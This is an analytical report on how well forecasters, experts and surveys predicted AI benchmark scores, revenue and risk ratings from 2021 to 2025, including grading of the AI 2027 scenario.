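Steinhardt recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Between August and the end of September 2021, 60 to 70 people forecast the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH, which Steinhardt's own research group had released, is a set of contest problems without multiple-choice options. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a video. The fourth benchmark, for robustness, measures how often a system correctly labels small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection after someone has altered them to mislead it.

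Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, split across the four dates with more money for the later ones. Steinhardt left out of his analysis two other questions, which asked how much computing power different countries and organisations would use. Prieto found that forecasts overestimated how fast compute would grow, so scores for these two questions might have made the contest look less one-sided.

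Steinhardt published the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast | Within the forecasters' 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 (altered images) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

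The forecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks and overestimated it on the fourth. The MATH and MMLU results were in the far upper tail of the forecast distribution. The other two were some way from the middle but within the range the forecasters had considered possible. If the 90% intervals had been well calibrated and the benchmarks independent, two or more of the four results would have fallen outside their intervals only about 5% of the time.

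The pattern somewhat worried Steinhardt because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties, such as robustness, were advancing slowly. The evidence for slow progress on safety is a single benchmark, on which the result was less than four points below the forecast.

The size of the MATH error depended heavily on the resolution date. The record of 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on a large amount of mathematical text, and Google released the result on the day the question resolved. Steinhardt was told that the timing was a coincidence. He later wrote that Minerva had raised the record from 7% to 50%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the question had resolved a day earlier.

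But the forecasts for the following years were also too low. In 2021 the forecasters expected a MATH score of 21% in June 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Minerva came within two points of the 2025 forecast three years early, and by June 2023 the record was 69.6%. A one-day difference in timing would have changed the direction of the error for 2022, but not for the other three dates.

### Did the forecasters do a bad job?

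Steinhardt considered three reasons why the forecasts might reflect his contest more than the outlook for AI. First, the prizes were small. Divided among the participants, $5,000 comes to about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 for each date. Second, Hypermind's interface sometimes limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter, which could have made the intervals too narrow. Third, the forecasters may have lacked skill, since professional forecasters mostly work on geopolitics.

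The limit on width explains some of the MMLU miss but little of the MATH miss. Eli Lifland, who later helped write up the AI 2025 survey, took part and published his forecasts. In a comment on Steinhardt's post, he estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result without the limit. On MATH, he hadn't used the widest distribution available. He would have put more weight on high scores if Hypermind had let him combine several distributions, as Metaculus does, but he was 90% confident that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

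Steinhardt had a second forecast that avoided all three problems. He had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH record in 2026. The group used software that did not restrict the shape of its distribution. Samotsvety had thought it only about 25% likely that the record in 2026 would be higher than the score Minerva reached in 2022.

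A reader of Steinhardt's post argued that the forecasters should have been less certain because MATH was new, and few models or ways of using them had been tried on it. The reader compared it with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. The reader thought forecasters should have given even a MATH score of 80% more than a 5% chance. The reader admitted to making this argument after seeing the result, and one comparison chosen in hindsight is weak evidence of how fast scores on new benchmarks usually rise.

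Steinhardt also suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters. He had been surprised in 2021 that the forecasters expected MATH scores above 50% by 2025, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. He also recalled someone telling his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But he could not check his suspicion, because no one had recorded the researchers' predictions. A year later, he had formal forecasts from AI experts, and they suggested the opposite.

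### The second round, from 2022 to 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt forecast June 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU and published his reasoning. He could then compare his forecasts with the Metaculus community's on the same date and with Hypermind's, which closed on 14 August.

The results were 69.6% on MATH, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that researchers had trained further on mathematics, and 86.4% on MMLU, from GPT-4. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt reported that these scores fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, so he had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and slightly too little on MMLU. Metaculus forecasters made similar predictions but expected a little more progress.

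Hypermind's forecast for MATH was good, with a distribution that was narrower than Steinhardt's and still contained the result. But for the second year running, the MMLU result fell far outside Hypermind's distribution. Its median in July 2022 was 72.5%, which Steinhardt thought too low at the time. He calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, would give about 74.2%.

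Hypermind's forecasters also had a month longer than Metaculus's and could have read Steinhardt's published reasoning, so they did not lack information. A commenter who had taken part in the contest thought that traders on Hypermind knew less about AI, and that the platform's display of the current record drew uninformed forecasters toward it. Another asked whether some people had entered a forecast the year before and never updated it. Either problem would lead forecasters to predict progress that was too slow, but neither commenter offered data.

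Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. For MATH, he had estimated how much various improvements could add, including more training on mathematics, better prompts for step-by-step reasoning, and a better way of choosing among several answers from the same model. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. The record rose by about 19 points. By his estimate, about eight came from training GPT-4 on correct step-by-step solutions, and most of the rest came from its larger size and better training. This breakdown is a guess made after the fact, since OpenAI had published few details about GPT-4.

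He had foreseen most of the sources of progress, but he had overlooked that a larger model usually learns from more data too, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects. The new record-holder, for example, had trained on far less mathematical text than Minerva. On MMLU he had correctly expected most of the gain to come from larger models.

The 69.6% figure also depends on which scores counted. The same researchers had a method for choosing the best of many answers that added about 10 points, but Steinhardt's rules disqualified it because it relied on disallowed training data. Soon after the question's closing date, other researchers reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool for running code. In the comments on Steinhardt's post, someone who had collected human scores for MATH argued that this should not count, because many contest problems become easy once a solver can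 try a thousand possibilities by computer, and the people who took the test had no calculators. Another commenter thought that tools should count because people will use AI systems with them. The choice of rules can change a benchmark record by more than the typical error in a good forecast.

Steinhardt drew a different conclusion about experts than he had in 2022. He ranked the Metaculus community and himself first, followed by the AI experts in the XPT, the XPT's superforecasters, and finally the Hypermind forecasters. He suggested that experts looked better than before because people who volunteer for a tournament may know more than the average researcher, and because experts probably think harder about a written forecast with money attached than about a casual remark. He also warned that his ranking of his own forecasts rested on only two questions. His ranking of the XPT groups was even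 less certain, since none of their forecasts had yet resolved.

### The AI questions in the XPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Most of the experts specialized in one of these subjects. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* both count 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but elsewhere the institute reverses these numbers. The closing survey had responses from 78 superforecasters and 59 experts, which fits either count.

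The recruitment notice, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament* (2022), described questions about the next three years, the next ten, and 30 years or more ahead. Participants made forecasts individually, then discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The main disagreement was over long-run threats, especially from AI, which worried specialists more than superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months.

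Forecasting in the XPT ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Forecasters predicted the best scores on MATH and MMLU in 2024, about two years ahead, and in 2030.

Steinhardt found one reason for concern in the superforecasters' early answers. In the first stage, which most people completed around July 2022, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had just raised the record to 50.3%. Steinhardt attributed the low forecasts to their failure to predict Minerva's result. He allowed that some of them might have run out of time, but he still thought the forecasts showed miscalibrated intuitions. The AI experts did not make this mistake, perhaps only because they learned of Minerva in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final stage. By then at least one participant had cited the first results of Steinhardt's contest as a warning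 not to underestimate progress.

In August 2023 Steinhardt could not yet score the final forecasts, which were for 2024, so he compared them with newer ones from the Metaculus community. With an extra year of information, Metaculus expected about 89% on MATH and 90% on MMLU in 2024. It gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU result would. For the AI experts' 95th percentiles, the chances were 15% and 30%. If the two groups' distributions had been right, all four chances would have been near 5%. Steinhardt's own median for MATH in 2024 was 80.7%, against the experts' 80%, but his forecast had a longer upper tail, and Metaculus gave only a 7% chance of a result above his 95th percentile. He thought the difference came from practice, since most new forecasters underestimate how wide their ranges need to be.

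By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* in September 2025 and summarized that paper in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a benchmark of questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

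The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened. For the three benchmarks, this is the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, because a forecast spread over a range gives almost no probability to any single score. For the Olympiad, participants forecast the year in which an AI system would win a gold medal, and systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

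| Event | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score for 2024 at least as high as the actual record | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best MMLU score for 2024 at least as high as the actual record | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Best QuALITY score at least as high as the actual record | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

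These probabilities should be compared with 50% rather than 100%, because the thresholds come from the results themselves and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would give them an average probability of 50%. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives the outcome's percentile in the forecast, which averages 0.75 for the experts and 0.90 for the superforecasters. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred on all four questions. The QuALITY result was close to the experts' median, at 0.57, while the superforecasters' lowest percentile on any question was 0.80. Superforecasters gave each outcome between a quarter and a half of the probability that experts gave it.

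The MATH result was at about the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' forecasts and the MMLU result at about the 93rd, slightly below the 95th percentile that Steinhardt feared they would pass. The same results were at the 79th and 75th percentiles of the experts' forecasts, so they were higher than the experts expected but not extraordinary.

The organisers could score the Olympiad question in 2025 only because the event had happened by then, so it deserves less weight than the others. Dillon identified the same selection effect in Metaculus' questions about dates. Without the Olympiad question, the average probabilities are 30.0% for the experts and 12.2% for the superforecasters, so both groups still seem to have underestimated the pace of progress.

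Small groups made some of these forecasts. Hadshar reports that only five AI experts answered one of the tournament's questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can, and nine answered another, while about 30 superforecasters answered each. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, the experts' figures for those questions reflect the views of fewer than ten people. Better language models also drove progress on all four surprises, so the surprises are not four separate pieces of evidence.

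Forecasts of the causes of AI progress were low too. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's answers with Epoch AI's estimates for a model of future AI development. Epoch AI put yearly growth in training spending at 34% to 91%, while the superforecasters' answers implied 6% to 11% and the experts' 6% to 20%. For improvements in algorithms, which let developers get the same performance from less computing power, the superforecasters' range was entirely below Epoch AI's, and the experts' overlapped only its lowest part. Epoch AI's figures are estimates rather than outcomes, so these comparisons don't measure accuracy. But they suggest one reason the benchmark forecasts were too slow, since someone who expects training budgets to grow by a tenth each year will probably expect modest gains in test scores.

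### How the same people did on everything else

On the XPT's climate questions, forecasters made the opposite error and overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

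The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did on both of these climate questions and on all four AI questions, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts and climate experts were largely different people, because the institute compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own field. Specialists may tend to expect more from the technology they work on, and AI experts may have happened to do so when progress was unusually fast. If so, their advantage on AI may owe less to skill than the four questions suggest. With only six questions on two technologies, it is hard to test this explanation against the simpler one that AI experts knew more about AI.

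Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Experts did better on the AI questions, so superforecasters must have done better on other subjects. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

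Individual participants did no better than two simple algorithms, "no change" and trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Suppose a question asks whether a terrorist group will use a biological weapon within two years. The no-change algorithm assigns a 0% chance, which is overconfident but earns a perfect Brier score of 0 if there is no attack. A careful person who says 5% scores 0.0025, which is slightly worse. If there is an attack, the algorithm scores 1, the worst score possible, and the careful person scores about 0.90.

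The algorithms' success on the whole set is therefore a poor guide to how well they would forecast AI progress. A no-change forecast for MATH made in October 2022 would have been about 50%, and within eight months the record was 19 points higher. A forecast based on extrapolation would have depended on the period used to measure the trend. The record stayed near 7% for most of the year before Minerva, then rose by 43 points in a day. Extending the trend from before the release would have implied almost no progress, while including the jump could have justified nearly any number up to 100%.

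The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. There is weak evidence that the median also beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Combining forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel out. It cannot remove an error that most people share, so if nearly all the forecasts underestimate the pace of progress, the median will too.

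The institute had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whose views on long-term risks to trust. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their median estimates of various risks by 2100. Accuracy barely correlated with any of these estimates, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI progress that occurred, and specialists were also more worried about AI in the long run. But the resolved questions neither support nor rule out the view that the more worried participants were better forecasters in general. Most of the 38 questions were unrelated to AI, and experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to many of the tournament's short-run questions, so those questions can't show which group was more accurate.

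### AI questions that resolve in 2030

The next group of XPT questions, which again includes MATH and MMLU, resolves in 2030, about eight years after participants made their forecasts. Scores on these benchmarks can't exceed 100%, and Metaculus already expected records of around 90% for 2024, so there will be little room for forecasts to underestimate progress by a wide margin.

The institute also plans to check three economic measures that AI could affect: US spending on computer research and development, the share of adults in the workforce in OECD countries, and the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services. Forecast errors on these measures will be harder to attribute to AI than errors on benchmarks, because recessions, ageing populations and changes in tax law also affect the measures.

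Two other questions are about whether AI will reach a general level of ability. Question 51 asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of superintelligent machines, will affirm that AGI exists by 2030. The other asks when developers will first have a single publicly known AI system that meets four criteria:

- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges actively try to tell it apart from a person.
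- It answers questions well across many fields of expertise.
- It does well on the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark.
- It learns to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from no more than 100 hours of play.

Hadshar gives the following median forecasts, with 90% intervals for the dates.

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists | 1% | 3% | 9% |
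| First system to meet all four criteria | 2060 (2035 to 2120) | 2046 (2029 to 2097) | 2046 (2029 to 2100) |

The date question may not resolve in 2030, but forecasters will learn something from it then. If a system meets all the criteria by the end of 2030, it will have done so at least four years before the superforecasters' interval begins, while the experts' intervals will contain the date unless it falls before 2029. If no system does, neither group will have been wrong yet. The selection effect that makes the Olympiad question hard to interpret applies here too.

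The answer to question 51 depends on Bostrom's judgment and his willingness to state it publicly, as well as on AI's abilities. The wording of such questions also matters. The superforecasters' median probability that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050 was 20.5%, but in the closing survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap systems that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the economy to a comparable degree. Hadshar says the forecasters' views appear inconsistent, though part of the gap could come from this stricter definition. The survey also offered no reward for accuracy and gave participants no chance to discuss their answers.

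## How well did forecasts made at the end of 2024 predict AI in 2025?

The Hypermind forecasters and the XPT's superforecasters were mostly generalists, and they underestimated language models. At the end of 2024, AI Digest surveyed people who followed AI closely and expected it to advance fast. They answered up to eleven questions about the end of 2025. Five were on benchmarks, four on OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were, one on AI companies' revenue and one on public concern about technology. In early 2026, Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

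### Who answered

AI Digest found most of its 421 respondents through posts on X and its monthly newsletter. Nearly three-quarters (73%) said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's analyst considered these views fairly common among people in AI safety, and guessed that the respondents expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world.

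The survey is therefore a poor guide to how well typical AI researchers or the public would have forecast 2025, but a better test of people who expect rapid progress. We would expect any bias in their forecasts to be toward overestimating the pace of progress, so any result that exceeded their forecasts probably exceeded nearly everyone's.

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened, with scores far above those of earlier models on two of the five benchmarks. Of the 413 respondents the AI Futures Project ranked at the end of the year, 138 had answered before the announcement and 275 after it. Each median therefore combines forecasts made before and after o3's scores were public.

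### The five benchmarks

The organisers chose benchmarks related to AI research because they wanted to know whether AI systems might soon speed up their own development. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The starting code scores 0, an expert engineer's solution scores 1, and a system that beats the expert scores above 1. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, and OSWorld has several hundred everyday computer tasks such as updating a spreadsheet. FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

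The last column of the table gives the improvement forecasters expected as a percentage of the actual improvement. A figure below 100% means AI improved more than they expected.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
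| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

Four of the five forecasts underestimated AI progress. Two of these were almost exactly right, but the other two, on Cybench and OSWorld, were far off.

The FrontierMath forecast looks like the most accurate of the five only because two errors cancelled out. Before OpenAI announced o3, the best score was 2%, and the median forecast was roughly 30 points below the final result. OpenAI then reported 24% for o3, already higher than the early respondents expected for the end of 2025. People who answered after that were about 10 points too high. The overall median was accurate because about a third of the respondents had answered early. If AI Digest had opened the survey a month later or closed it a month earlier, the forecast would have been less accurate.

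The late respondents also started from a figure that was too high. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, but Epoch AI's tests, which determined the outcome of the forecast question, gave o3 at most about 18.7%. Epoch AI's analyst also overestimated progress, predicting in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by December. The analyst attributed the error to reading too much into o3's sudden jump and to assuming that systems would solve the easier problems first. The difficulty labels did not match how hard the problems were for models, the analyst explained, partly because models can guess some answers by informal reasoning.

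The RE-Bench forecast may be less accurate than it appears, because the question covered all seven tasks and the score of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five. The survey's background material put the tasks' ceilings between 1.25 and 2.53, so the highest possible average depends on which tasks are included. It is about 1.82 over all seven and between 1.54 and 2.03 over five. Epoch AI also thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which had no RE-Bench score, could plausibly have scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro, in which case the forecast would have underestimated progress.

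Respondents who forecast 1.2 or more on RE-Bench argued that companies would train their models heavily for tasks like these, and that quick feedback on each attempt suits reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Those with mid-range forecasts mostly extrapolated from past improvement, but reached different forecasts because they used different data. A few respondents forecast scores above 1.82 and probably had not considered whether such a score was possible.

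On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI found two main causes in the few dozen written explanations. Some respondents did not extrapolate the recent trend and said the tasks looked hard. Many others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. But Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had recreated from the original 40.

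A third cause was that AI Digest gave its respondents an outdated starting value. It told them that the best Cybench score was 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, a result that Binksmith and colleagues learned of only later. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, to 62%. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, so the outdated figure could account for up to half of the miss.

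After Epoch AI revised the outcome for OSWorld, the median forecast was about 13 points too low, twice the earlier gap. The revised score is just above the 72.4% that computer science students achieved when the benchmark's makers tested them. Respondents who expected fast progress thought the tasks were engineering problems that more time and effort would solve. Those who expected slow progress thought models would struggle because they would have to understand images of a screen. Epoch AI judged this argument overstated because a system can do much of OSWorld without looking at the screen, though few people probably knew that at the time.

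But OSWorld scores from different months are hard to compare. The makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and have since rewritten about a tenth of the instructions. Another tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so some of the measured gain could come from changes in the test.

### What the audit of SWE-bench Verified changes

SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which progress was clearly slower than the median forecast. Respondents who expected high scores argued that the tasks suited reasoning models and that companies trained their models specifically for this test. They also expected scores to climb quickly and then level off at around 90%.

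Epoch AI's analyst thought these arguments were broadly right and was puzzled that they led to a wrong forecast. Flawed problems seemed unlikely to explain the error, because earlier analyses had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. The many models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, so scores higher than 80.9% looked possible.

OpenAI then audited the benchmark in February 2026. According to The Decoder's report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the auditors checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, which is below the median forecast of 88%.

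The auditors also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises scores, while the flawed tests lower them. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions, which may be how models collectively solved 87% of the problems. The two faults make the 80.9% score hard to interpret. Flawed tests probably explain much of the seven-point overshoot, so it is weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress in coding. Epoch AI itself rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

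### Risk ratings, revenue and public concern

The other six questions were about the effects of AI and its dangers.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rates a model at least "medium" risk for cybersecurity | Low | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model at least "high" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium | 30% | Yes |
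| OpenAI rates a model at least "medium" risk for autonomy | Low | 65% | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model at least "high" risk for persuasion | Medium | 40% | No answer |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The first four questions used the risk levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking catastrophic dangers from its models. On the three that resolved, the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Most of the error came from the weapons question. A model reached the "high" level if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it could give anyone with basic training meaningful help in making a known one. Many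 respondents argued that models would not invent new threats, and Epoch AI's analyst thinks they were right. But they also did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help, which GPT-5.2 seems to have done.

In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve the weapons question as ambiguous, because OpenAI had replaced the framework in April with one that tracks biological and chemical dangers differently. If they had, only the other two questions would have counted, and their average Brier score was 0.14. Whether this group of forecasts was good or poor depends on a judgment about one question, so the group is weak evidence of how well people forecast risk levels.

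The revenue forecast was the survey's largest miss. The three companies' annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was nearly twice the median forecast. Epoch AI considered whether respondents had confused this with total revenue for the year, which would be much lower. Of 33 written explanations, nine mentioned annualized revenue, two were clearly about the full year and 22 were too vague to tell. Eli Lifland, who helped run the survey, noted that the confusion would matter little for anyone who multiplied the starting value by an expected growth rate, because the starting value was already annualized.

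AI Digest's starting value of $4.7 billion was too low because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of the year, the total was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow by a factor of about 3.4, which from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The old figure accounts for around 40% of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose by a factor of about 4.8 in a year while many respondents expected it to double or triple.

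The share of Americans who name technology as the country's main problem in Gallup's monthly poll rose from about 0.4% to about 0.6%. The median forecast of about 2% was more than three times the actual share, but it was only about 1.4 percentage points too high, and errors of that size are easy to make when a quantity is close to zero. Some of those who forecast more than 5% thought that job losses and worries about AI safety would draw much more public attention. Epoch AI's analyst suspected that most people had picked a round number like 1% or 2%.

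Epoch AI concluded that the respondents were mostly right about benchmarks but had mixed results on everything else, probably in part because they had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from.

Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, with between 111 and 149 usable ones for each question.

| Question | Share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
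| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 57.7% |

The average is about 77%, so the ranges were roughly as wide as they should have been. Even on revenue, more than half of these respondents gave ranges that included the actual result. The OSWorld figure probably refers to the outcome before it was revised. The percentages cover only seven outcomes, because everyone who answered a given question was forecasting the same one.

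### Did expecting powerful AI soon make for better forecasts?

Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. On the benchmark questions, the first group scored −0.014 on average and the second 0.059, where higher is better. The gap is small compared with the leaderboard's range of about −6 to 2, and it is not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

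People who expected human-level AI sooner also tended to expect higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far away, if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress toward it. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median forecast for artificial general intelligence was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that it is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about what benchmark scores show about progress toward it.

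Survey respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast the benchmarks as well as those who expected them sooner, so accuracy on these questions does not favour 2030 over a later date. This weakens an inference by the AI Futures Project, which noted that the median respondent expected such machines in 2030 and that the benchmark forecasts were about right. The group wrote that this "would naively indicate" that AI is on track to get there by 2030.

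Three members of the AI Futures Project's staff who shared their names ranked 10th, 16th and 41st of 413 respondents. Daniel Kokotajlo, who ranked 41st, was 8th among those who answered before the o3 announcement. The group is known for expecting very rapid progress, and each of the three did worst, relative to other respondents, on a benchmark where he had overestimated progress. Lifland kept his own rank private because he was in charge of the resolutions and chose the scoring method.

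Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third. She answered on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement, and later scored herself on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 passed her forecast within days. She greatly underestimated revenue, forecasting about $17 billion when the actual figure was about $30.5 billion. She called this the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be.

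Cotra first blamed her revenue error on misreading the question, because the companies' total revenue for 2025 was very close to her $17 billion. She then realised that she must have multiplied AI Digest's starting value by an expected growth rate, so misreading the question would not have affected her answer. She thought her forecast would have been only somewhat too low if the starting value had been $6.4 billion.

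### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project used a different method to check *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. The scenario describes, with dates and numbers, how companies automate coding and then build superintelligent machines in 2027. Each of the survey's forecasts can be scored by how far it was from the outcome. Because a scenario is a single path, the project instead measured how fast events were moving along it, which it calls the pace of progress. The pace is 1 if events keep to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 if they move half as fast.

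Company valuations show how the measure works. OpenAI was worth about $300 billion when the group published the scenario, which had the leading company reaching $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication instead of two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, put the overall pace at about 65% and judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on schedule. The results for individual measures varied widely:

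- **Benchmark scores:** The authors predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- **Computing power:** Growth was mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training run.
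- **Coding speed-up:** Progress was far behind schedule on the authors' estimate of how much AI accelerates software work in AI research.

The overall figure depends heavily on how the group averages these results. Seven of its 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Averaging the predictions within each category and then combining the categories gave a pace between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

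The two methods differ because a mean over all 15 predictions gives a lot of weight to the seven about computing power. If those seven had been exactly on schedule, a mean of 75% would imply that the other eight averaged only 53%. Averaging by category stops the seven from dominating. The group preferred this method because its main uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, which is a reasonable choice. The method also gave the less flattering result for the scenario, which is somewhat reassuring because the group was grading its own work.

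The result depends just as much on which forecast path progress is compared with. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI model completes at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon for coding was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph that the group originally published, which contained an error.

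A writer on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects things only indirectly related to what AI can do in the real world, such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and noted that the coding speed-up was at only 17% of the predicted level. That figure is low partly because the group that wrote the scenario now thinks AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than it had assumed, so its estimate for the end of the year is close to its original estimate for the start. There is also little evidence for any estimate. In a randomized trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, while Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speed-up.

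The scenario was faster than some of its authors expected, so a pace below 1 does not show that their forecasts were too fast on average. In it, an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers arrives in March 2027, but Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030. The 65% figure measures only how far reality lagged behind this one fast scenario. The survey is better suited to measuring whether forecasters tend to predict progress that is too fast or too slow.

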